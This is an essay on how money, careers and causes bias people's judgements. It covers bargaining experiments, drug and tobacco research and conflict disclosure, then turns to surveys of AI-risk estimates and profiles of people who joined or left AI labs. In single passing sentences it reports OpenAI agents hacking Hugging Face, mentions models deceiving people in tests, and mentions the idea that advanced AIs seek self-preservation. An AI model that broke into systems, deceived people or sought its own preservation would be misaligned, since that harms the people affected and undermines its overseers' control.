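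When people knew their side first, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $18,555 on average, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was $6,936, small enough to be due to chance, and 6 percent failed to settle. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the design rests on the idea that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

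This experiment comes close to isolating motivated reasoning from the other three routes by which a stake can affect a stated view. The researchers assigned the sides at random, which rules out selection, and they used everyone's guesses, which rules out filtering. The $1 bonus gave participants a reason to write what they thought, but it is a weak guard against strategic speech.

The effect may be smaller than the original numbers suggest. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, partly because participants' lopsided weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the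 drop in settlements.

People can also become biased without any money at stake. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students argue a real insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court hearing, most of them within 40 minutes of learning their roles. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 percent of those who had argued for the defendant. Reminding some students first that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

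Spamann doubts that motive explains such results, because the bias persists after people have given up their role and have nothing left to gain. Building a case for one side may make its arguments seem to fit together better. If so, a PauseAI campaigner and a lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz could both come to believe their positions by arguing for them, whatever they earn. Spamann also points out that the 30-point difference is consistent with 70 percent of the students being unbiased.

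*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side's list of comparable districts favoured its own position. Autor notes, among other weaknesses, that negotiators may have named those districts strategically. People arguing about AI also choose their comparisons. Andreessen compares AI with electric lighting and radio, while the 2023 extinction statement ranks it with pandemics and nuclear war.

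Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found a simple remedy. They gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked about half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. With the list, the gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 rather than $21,783, and 4 percent of pairs failed to settle rather than 35 percent. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Accusations of bias in the AI debate may work no better, since each side mostly directs them at the other.

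### Drug trials and second-hand smoke

The largest body of evidence on financial stakes comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 studies with other sponsors reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 in every 100 manufacturer-sponsored ones would.

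The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment), so poor technique does not explain the difference. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. This suggests motivated reasoning or strategic speech, because a gap between results and conclusions arises after the data are collected.

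The rest of the difference could come from any of the four routes. A company may hire researchers who already believe in its drug, or publish only its successes. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference is not bias. Cochrane's reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They found only four papers on harmful side effects, the closest parallel to whether AI is dangerous. Those papers were consistent with sponsored studies being a third less likely than other studies to report favourable results, or almost three times as likely.

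Research on second-hand smoke bears more directly on claims of harmlessness. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The reviews' quality, topic, year of publication and peer-review status did not explain the difference.

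Later research contradicted the industry's reviewers. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) summarised 16 meta-analyses and found that passive smoking significantly raised the risk of 11 of the 25 health problems they covered. But Barnes and Bero's figures cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, because a tobacco company could produce the same pattern by finding scientists who already doubted the danger and paying them to write.

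Internal documents can reveal what a sponsor intended. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) used them to trace a study that the industry had cited against smoking bans since 1996. In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, a reply to the study's defender, Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) wrote that the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds had originated the study and kept substantial control of it. The study mixed workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. Two of these critics worked at a centre for tobacco control and so had their own cause, but other people can check the documents. They are good evidence of the sponsor's strategy but don't settle what its scientists believed. Outsiders seldom get such material about AI companies, though Brockman's notes are an exception.

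### Loyalty and good causes

Psychotherapists often run trials of treatments they invented or teach. Luborsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, looked at 29 comparisons of therapies and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' preferences and the results, where 1 is a perfect match. Munder and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses and found a much weaker average correlation of about 0.26. The correlation was stronger in meta-analyses by authors who believed that researchers' preferences bias results.

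Researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it worked, in which case their preferences would match their results even if nobody misjudged the evidence. A team that believes in a treatment may also deliver it more skilfully, so that more of its patients recover. Such trials therefore can't separate motivated reasoning from selection or from real differences between treatments. The same problem would arise if safety researchers who expect models to deceive people reported more deception than sceptics did, since they might be reading ambiguous transcripts unfairly or designing better tests.

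In *White Hat Bias*, Cope and Allison (2010) coined that term for distorting evidence to serve ends that people consider righteous. They studied how later papers described two trials of efforts to reduce young people's consumption of sugary drinks. The trials had given limited evidence of an effect on weight, but about 84 percent of the papers citing one trial and 67 percent of those citing the other overstated the evidence. Papers rarely understated it.

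Many of the people who overstated these results probably just wanted children to be healthier. Some may have exaggerated on purpose, and others may have copied a summary without reading the trial, but readers can't tell which from the citations alone. Cope and Allison also had an interest in the subject, because they disclosed receiving money from food and drink companies, but readers can check their finding by comparing the citations with the trials. Their finding is the closest parallel to the ControlAI adviser's account of passing on alarming test results and seldom mentioning reassuring ones.

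### Declaring a conflict

METR discloses its social ties to lab staff, and Coefficient's chief executive disclosed his wife's job at a grantee. Such disclosures let readers discount a speaker's claims, but they may also change what the speaker says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Clients saw a jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could study the jar closely and sent clients a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more if the client guessed accurately, and others if the client guessed high.

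Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48 on average, while those who gained from high guesses suggested $20.16. When clients knew about the conflict, the average suggestion rose to $24.16. Those clients discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers examined two reasons why disclosure might lead advisers to exaggerate. Advisers who expect a discount may inflate their figures to cancel it, which is strategic speech. They may also feel that a client who was fairly warned has no right to complain. Because the experimenters controlled both the pay and the disclosure, neither selection nor filtering can explain the result. Some advisers, however, may not have known they were exaggerating.

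The effect of disclosure on advisers has held up better than its effect on clients. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one direct replication, published by Sunita Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. But Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made clients less accurate or led them to discount the advice more. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reported six experiments in which disclosure could lower clients' trust yet make them feel more obliged to follow the advice. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that clients could worry that refusing the advice would look like an accusation, even when the conflict was not financial.

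Critics of the coin-jar experiments point out that advisers had little to lose by exaggerating. In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when clients could punish bad advice or when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. But in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, an experiment in which clients rated their advisers, concern about ratings restrained advisers only when they did not have to disclose their conflict of interest.

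Disclosure seems to work best when people can avoid the conflict of interest altogether, because having to disclose it gives them a reason to avoid it. METR avoids one such conflict by refusing gifts from lab employees, which is probably better than accepting the gifts and disclosing them.

### From coin jars to extinction

The best evidence on money concerns companies whose products sell better when people think they are effective or harmless. Nvidia, venture investors and labs' product teams are in a similar position when they say catastrophic risk is low. For nonprofits and safety researchers, whose stakes mostly favour alarm, the nearest parallels are the studies of therapists and sugary drinks, which are harder to interpret. This difference in evidence doesn't show that money distorts judgement more than a cause does, because researchers can look up who paid for a trial much more easily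 than they can measure how much its authors cared.

Catastrophic AI risk also has no past cases to score predictions against. An estimate of the chance of extinction could therefore be badly biased for decades without anyone proving it, whereas hundreds of studies eventually exposed the bias of the tobacco industry's reviewers. Bias may also be larger when evidence is harder to interpret. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured themselves, and that ambiguity and complexity made these judgements more self-serving.

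Researchers could still measure bias about AI without knowing the true risk. The Supreme Court never heard the case that Spamann's students argued, so nobody could check which prediction was right. But both groups had the same materials and were assigned their roles at random, so the systematic difference between their predictions had to come from the roles. An experimenter could give students one file of test results from AI models, randomly assign them to argue for a lab or for PauseAI, and ask them all for the probability of catastrophe. This would measure how an afternoon of advocacy affects an estimate, but not the effect of having a salary, friends and shares tied to one side for ten years.

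Spamann's result also suggests roughly how large such a bias might be. Predictions of 50 and 20 percent differ by a factor of four in odds. If Lena's job at the lab had cut her odds of catastrophe by the same factor, her 2 percent would have been about 7.5 percent without it. Her classmate's estimate is 30 percent, so a bias of that size would leave most of their disagreement unexplained. The comparison is loose, because Spamann's figures are shares of students who picked a winner, not probabilities, and a career may have a much stronger effect than a classroom exercise.

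The most promising remedy to borrow is asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case. A lab executive could list the best reasons to stop training, and a campaigner the best reasons to think AI will stay under control. Babcock's students could be honest without putting themselves at a disadvantage, because nothing suggests that their opponents saw the lists. Executives and campaigners would probably be more candid if they could keep their lists private, since an executive's might end up in a lawsuit and a campaigner's in a rival's advertisement.

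## Whether risk estimates differ between groups with different stakes

AI researchers at universities and at companies give almost the same estimate of catastrophic risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, both groups gave a median answer of 5 percent.

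Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100 percent among five possible results. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics. The median industry researcher gave 12.75 percent to an extremely good result and 30 percent to a fairly good one, while the median academic gave 10 and 25 percent. Both gave 5 percent to an extremely bad result. Industry researchers may be more hopeful because they profit from AI, but people who expect AI to do good are also more likely to work for a company that makes it.

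Estimates differed more by how much people had thought about the subject than by who employed them. The median estimate for extinction or its equivalent was 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5 percent among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that this may be a selection effect, since worried people think about AI more. They also report that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot, and 34 percent of those who had thought little, put the chance of an extremely bad result above 10 percent. These figures are less safe to rely on than the medians because they are hard to reconcile with the overall total. Only 38 percent of all respondents gave such a result at least a 10 percent chance, so almost nobody who had thought about the subject a moderate amount could have done so.

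### The newest figures

AI Impacts has run this survey four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises them.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median risk of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean risk | 16.2% | 18.3% |
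| Would prefer faster AI progress | 38% | 34% |
| Would prefer slower AI progress | 35% | 34% |
| Would prefer much slower progress | 5% | 9% |

The median doubled, but opinion changed much less. People asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers such as 5 or 10 percent, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few respondents change their minds. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, depending on how the question was worded. In 2024, the share was 51 percent across all the wordings.

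These are the latest figures from the series, but AI Impacts collected the answers 19 months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The summer's incidents may have changed many minds, but people also answer differently when they can choose "stop", and the two surveys may have reached different researchers.

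### Safety researchers and everyone else

The gap is much larger when safety researchers are counted separately. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers to five of the statements were as follows.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
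|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The top three rows mostly fit what each group stands to gain, but the other two don't. People in industry have a commercial reason to say that today's methods will lead to AGI, yet they doubted it the most. They were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, although it can delay their products.

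Neither pattern supports a firm conclusion. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, and the industry figures appear to come from 14 people. Most of the safety researchers came from Field's own fellowship in Cambridge.

Field attributes the disagreement to differences in knowledge, not money. Among all the experts, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests they might worry more if they read more, but people who already find the danger silly have little reason to read about it, so their lack of concern could also explain their unfamiliarity.

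The people most committed to AI safety give the highest risk estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the safety community put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25 percent. That is two and a half times the AI researchers' median, even though the researchers' question had no deadline. The safety group's jobs and reputations give them an incentive to estimate high, but their estimates would also be high if people choose those jobs because they are worried.

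### Forecasters who argued for months

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, are a useful comparison because few of them make their living from AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which they debated experts. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that after months of exchanging arguments, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

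FRI then tried a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Twenty-two people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, argued for several weeks. Neither group's risk estimate changed much. The worried group ended at about 20 percent and the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, at 0.12 percent.

The experts' stakes could explain why they barely lowered their risk estimates, but the superforecasters barely changed theirs either, and they also have reputations to protect. Those reputations were built on expecting the world to change less than excited people predict, a habit that works well in politics but may work badly for AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021 had expected.

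The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Experts and superforecasters agree more on narrower questions about the nearer future. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median member of both groups expects the number of the ten largest economies under authoritarian rule to stay at about two, currently China and Russia. Experts see a roughly 25 percent chance that two more large democracies turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how fast AI will progress.

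Panel members can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, some forecasters took it as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict it soon. Others thought governments would feel less need to act because companies were restraining themselves.

In the spring of 2026, FRI asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article draws on the panel to conclude that AI probably won't kill us all, but that the odds are still worryingly high. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. The lab heads profit when people believe in rapid progress, but they also see unreleased models that most experts don't.

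A single talk can change the estimates of people new to the subject more than those weeks of argument did. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled a Harvard audience anonymously before and after Soares spoke about his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 33 percent gave a higher estimate afterwards and 7 percent a lower one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among those who knew only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

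Soares runs MIRI and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in showing that his argument persuades people. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Still, if experts' estimates hardly respond to good arguments, a share grant may not change them much either, or the experts' stakes may be the reason they don't respond. The polls can't separate these explanations because nobody asked the experts what they owned.

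### Small changes in the question

The median risk estimate is the same for researchers in academia and industry, but the wording of the question can double it. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general, and others about the same outcomes caused by humans failing to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median estimate was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question. The 2022 survey had the same gap.

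The FRI tournament team found a far bigger effect among college graduates. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace defends the survey, describes how the team told some people about unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A millionfold cut would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this only once, and that the people who have thought most about AI, who must have come across other small probabilities, don't give lower numbers. This is a reasonable argument that people mean it when they say 5 percent, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

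Estimates depend just as much on how a survey defines catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025 and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. This result is less alarming than it sounds next to the other surveys, because catastrophic could mean $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, about one in every 8,000 people alive.

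Even the AI Impacts question covers more than extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from early 2024 announcing that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace herself says it isn't clear how much of that 5 percent is literal extinction, and there are signs that it may be a small part.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer was 23 percent. FRI first reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share can be very different from the probability. If everyone were sure that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it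 would be zero.

People who want to play down extinction risk like to cite a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. This is probably the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace criticises for its 4 percent response rate and for excluding a fifth of the completed answers. Even if the 3 percent is right, it doesn't contradict a median estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction, so lobbyists can accurately quote the first figure and campaigners the second. A researcher can think extinction has a one in ten chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. In AI Impacts' own 2024 survey, 83 percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 45 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

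A low estimate can also mean that someone expects the warnings to work. One reader of Hanania pointed out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that some optimistic forecasters probably assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Kestin and Soares dealt with this by telling their audience to assume that companies went largely unimpeded. Without such an instruction, an accelerationist who thinks AI is harmless could give the same 2 percent estimate as a supporter of strict laws who expects them to pass.

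### Who answers

Most of the people AI Impacts contacts don't reply, including 85 percent in 2023. If all of those people thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. Grace has good reasons to think it is much higher. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, respondents got $50, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Most convincingly, people who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken part to warn others about AI.

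That check would detect a surplus of worried people, but not a shortage of people at the labs with a lot to lose. Fifty dollars is little incentive for someone with $2 million in Anthropic shares to respond, and a lab employee may wonder who will see the answers. AI Impacts believes that its 2024 sample has too few frontier lab researchers, but for a simpler reason, which is that their employers now publish less in the places where it looks for names.

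Some people decline surveys on AI because of a cause they support. When AI Impacts asked those who declined its 2024 survey to say why, only 12 answered. Two of them objected to the survey's likely effects, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down or drawing attention from present harms to distant ones. An accelerationist could have raised the first objection, and an ethics critic the second.

The survey's funder also has a stake. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2023 round, and a high estimate of risk makes its grants look wise. Grace says that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. That isn't very reassuring if donors give easily because they like the results. It is more reassuring that her team registered its analysis in advance and has kept the questions almost unchanged since 2016, before most of today's funding existed.

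### What "industry" hides

"Industry" is a poor measure of what someone stands to gain, because it includes both an OpenAI researcher with millions in shares and an engineer who detects card fraud for a bank. The Abdallas found that "academia" includes many professors whose students get funding from technology companies. If one in ten industry respondents worked at a frontier lab and owning shares led them to halve their risk estimates, the industry median would hardly change.

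Medians also don't reflect changes at the extremes. Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent, so a quarter of researchers were at or below 1 percent and a quarter were at or above 25 percent. People who write books, run campaigns or give evidence to legislators come disproportionately from those two groups. If fame pushed every worried campaigner's estimate from 30 percent to 90 percent, the median would not change.

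Equal medians also don't prove that stakes have no effect, because two effects can cancel out. Suppose the researchers who go into industry start with a median risk estimate of 8 percent, because people who expect AI to be very powerful both fear it and want to build it. Those who stay in universities start at 5 percent. If salaries and shares then bring the industry group down to 5 percent as well, a survey will find no difference, even though the money has lowered that group's estimate by more than a third.

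### Twenty-eight recruits

Groups can differ widely in their risk estimates even when stakes have no effect on those estimates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 20 percent and the other 800 put it at 2 percent, for an average of 5.6 percent. Safety nonprofits then start hiring, and one in ten of the worried researchers joins them, along with one in a hundred of the rest.

The nonprofits end up with 20 worried people and eight unworried ones. Their average is (20 × 20 + 8 × 2) / 28, or about 15 percent, nearly three times the average for the whole field. The medians differ even more, at 20 percent in the nonprofits and 2 percent overall. Nobody changed their mind because of their salary, though a critic might say that these people are paid to be afraid.

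The size of the gap depends on how strongly people's views on risk affect where they work. If worried people were only twice as likely as others to join the nonprofits, the nonprofits' average estimate would be 8 percent. A strong effect is quite plausible, since few people would spend their careers trying to prevent something they consider almost impossible.

Suppose instead that the nonprofits hire 28 people at random, with an average risk estimate of 5.6 percent, and that three years of salary, friends and fundraising raise that average to 15 percent. A survey taken at the end would give the same averages as before. The two cases differ only in what the recruits believed when they applied, which a one-time survey can't measure.

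### Asking the same people twice

To tell them apart, researchers would have to question the same people before and after their stakes change. They could ask several hundred doctoral students and young researchers for a risk estimate every six months, in the same words, for perhaps five years. Each time, participants would also report their employer, their funder, and roughly how much they hold in AI shares. During the study, some would move to labs or nonprofits and others would stay where they were.

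The first round of answers would measure selection, meaning whether the future lab employees already differed from the future campaigners. Later rounds would show whether their estimates moved apart after they took the jobs. People who took neither job are needed for comparison, because news affects everyone's estimates. Suppose academics and future lab employees both average 8 percent, and then an AI system causes a serious accident. A year later, the academics average 12 percent and the new lab employees 9 percent. The lab employees' answers alone would suggest that the job had made them slightly more worried. But judging by the academics, they would probably have averaged 12 percent if they hadn't taken the job.

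A study that surveyed the same people twice would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point effect, if their estimates typically change by about 15 points either way between rounds. A study that surveyed each group only once would need about 330 people per group, given how widely answers varied in Grace and colleagues' survey. Field's survey had perhaps 14 people from industry and seven from safety.

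However, a new job brings new information as well as new money. Someone who joins a lab and becomes less worried may have seen that its safety team is good. It would help to find people whose holdings change while their work stays the same. Anthropic's shares rose by 65 percent in eight days between late November and early December 2026, which increased its employees' wealth but gave most of them no new information about AI. But the company announced its training delay in the same week, and that could also have changed their estimates.

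Anthropic's matching gifts might offer a cleaner test, because longer-serving employees get the three-to-one match and newer ones don't. Two people hired a few weeks apart, on either side of the cutoff, could do the same job but have very different sums tied to the share price. If those with the bigger match consistently gave lower risk estimates, it would be hard to attribute the difference to selection or inside knowledge.

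Anonymity would matter throughout the survey. A commenter on an earlier survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, wondered whether people who expect to be quoted by name give lower estimates. Researchers could test this by collecting anonymous estimates, then asking a random half of the participants for a second estimate to publish under their names. Comparing the two estimates would help separate strategic speech from motivated reasoning. A university with no funding from AI labs could keep the names, so that no employer saw who gave which anonymous estimate.

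Anthropic's seven founders would be almost impossible to include in a survey, because no table could keep the answers of so few people anonymous. The first answers from staff would need to be collected soon, because staff can sell more of their shares early in 2027.

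## People whose stakes changed

Nobody has yet surveyed the same people before and after they joined or left an AI lab, but several prominent people have made public statements at each stage. Their stated odds of catastrophe, the remedy they favour and their tone are best considered separately, because one can change without the others. For example, someone can still put the odds at 20 percent but stop calling for a moratorium, or describe the same danger more calmly.

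### Leaving a lab

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about AI before he left Google. In 2015, two years after joining the company, he told *The New Yorker* that he expected nothing like human-level AI before 2070. In March 2023, he told CBS News that general AI might be 20 years away or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He left Google about five weeks later. In December 2024, he told the BBC that the chance of extinction within 30 years was 10 to 20 percent.

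Leaving Google can't explain the shift in Hinton's views, because it began while the company was still paying him. The chatbots of that winter are a likelier cause, and Hinton credits them. In 2023 he thought a halt was unrealistic and mainly asked for more research on keeping AI under control, but in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. By then models were much stronger, but he had also won a Nobel Prize and gained a large audience for his warnings.

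Jacob Coxon said almost nothing in public about AI risk before he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, so accounts of his earlier views rely on what he and others remember. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of rogue AI, at school. But a colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher", and a friend failed to talk him out of working on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs huge amounts of data. Coxon says he already worried about superintelligence then, but assumed governments would slow development if necessary. If he remembers correctly, his trust in governments and labs changed more than his view of the technology.

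Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He came to feel that even safety work there made him "complicit in the race". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The first would have vested in November, the month the company listed.

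His proposals have varied with his audience. In the resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translates, he hoped American labs would agree on a pace, and thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be needed to prevent a global race. Four weeks later he told New York City councillors that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its present course, according to Exame's *Ele ajudou a criar as IAs* (2026). At the same hearing he said only that "maybe" some kind of slowdown was needed. This was his mildest proposal, though it came with his highest estimate of the risk, perhaps because a city council can do little about a global race. In November he told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to let AI develop its own successors.

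Coxon also kept his OpenAI shares, so for two months he campaigned for a slowdown that could have made him poorer. At Stanford on 9 November he called the shares "blood money" but said he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations after people mocked him online. Within days, his reputation had evidently come to matter more to him than a possible fortune. The organisations he chooses will now have a reason to hope that OpenAI's share price rises.

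A person who resigns so publicly gains a reason to believe that resigning was necessary. But NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back to a lab. These admissions count against the idea that he is just defending his decision, although he expressed no similar doubt about the danger.

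Some colleagues who stayed were as worried as he was. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction within a decade at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. thezvi argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that most interviews about extinction come from former employees because labs discourage current employees from speaking, mainly through cultural pressure. If so, people who speak out after leaving a lab may have held much the same views while they worked there.

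Yann LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", systems designed to learn how the physical world behaves instead of mainly predicting text. The company benefits if investors think chatbots are a dead end. LeCun had already argued this at Meta, and he published a design for an alternative in 2022, more than three years before he started the company. In 2023 he also called fears that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". His views led to the company, but he now has more to lose by abandoning them.

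LeCun's doubts about chatbots help his company directly, but his doubts about catastrophe will be harder to maintain if the company succeeds. He has often argued that present systems are too limited to be dangerous. The company is trying to build a machine that understands the world and plans in it, and such a machine would not have those limits. He says engineers could control it by building in fixed objectives and guardrails. That claim deserves the closest scrutiny because his investors need it to be true.

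### Joining one

Holden Karnofsky had a stake in Anthropic long before he worked there. Mathews and Goldman (2025) confirmed that he joined in January 2025, but in 2023 an 80,000 Hours podcast had already disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president. In that interview, he said humanity needed four things to handle advanced AI well: a successful and careful AI lab, alignment research, standards with monitoring, and information security.

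In July 2025, as an Anthropic employee, Karnofsky still thought a lab could reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to copy and by trying out rules that regulators could later impose. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* also reports his view that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, though he put the odds of a good outcome at roughly even. Taking the job doesn't seem to have changed his proposed remedy, but comparing his views only from 2023 onward can't show whether his marriage had already changed it.

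In a forum comment, Karnofsky wrote that he had expected readers to assume his wife owned significant Anthropic equity, and that he had now said so explicitly and disclosed her OpenAI equity as well. He declined to give the amount, but said he had not meant to suggest that the conflict of interest wasn't affecting his views.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2021 report that power-seeking AI had a 5 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised this to more than 10 percent. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), published between the two jobs, put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits. He added that Anthropic might cause this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. His estimate,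 which had risen while he worked for a funder of AI safety, did not fall when he accepted a job at a lab.

He joined to help design Claude's character, including the document that specifies how it should behave. He acknowledged the objection that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such a document, however well people write it. But he expected even obedient models to pose some risk, and he wanted to see frontier development from the inside. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, partly because he felt worse when he imagined the industry without it, but he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

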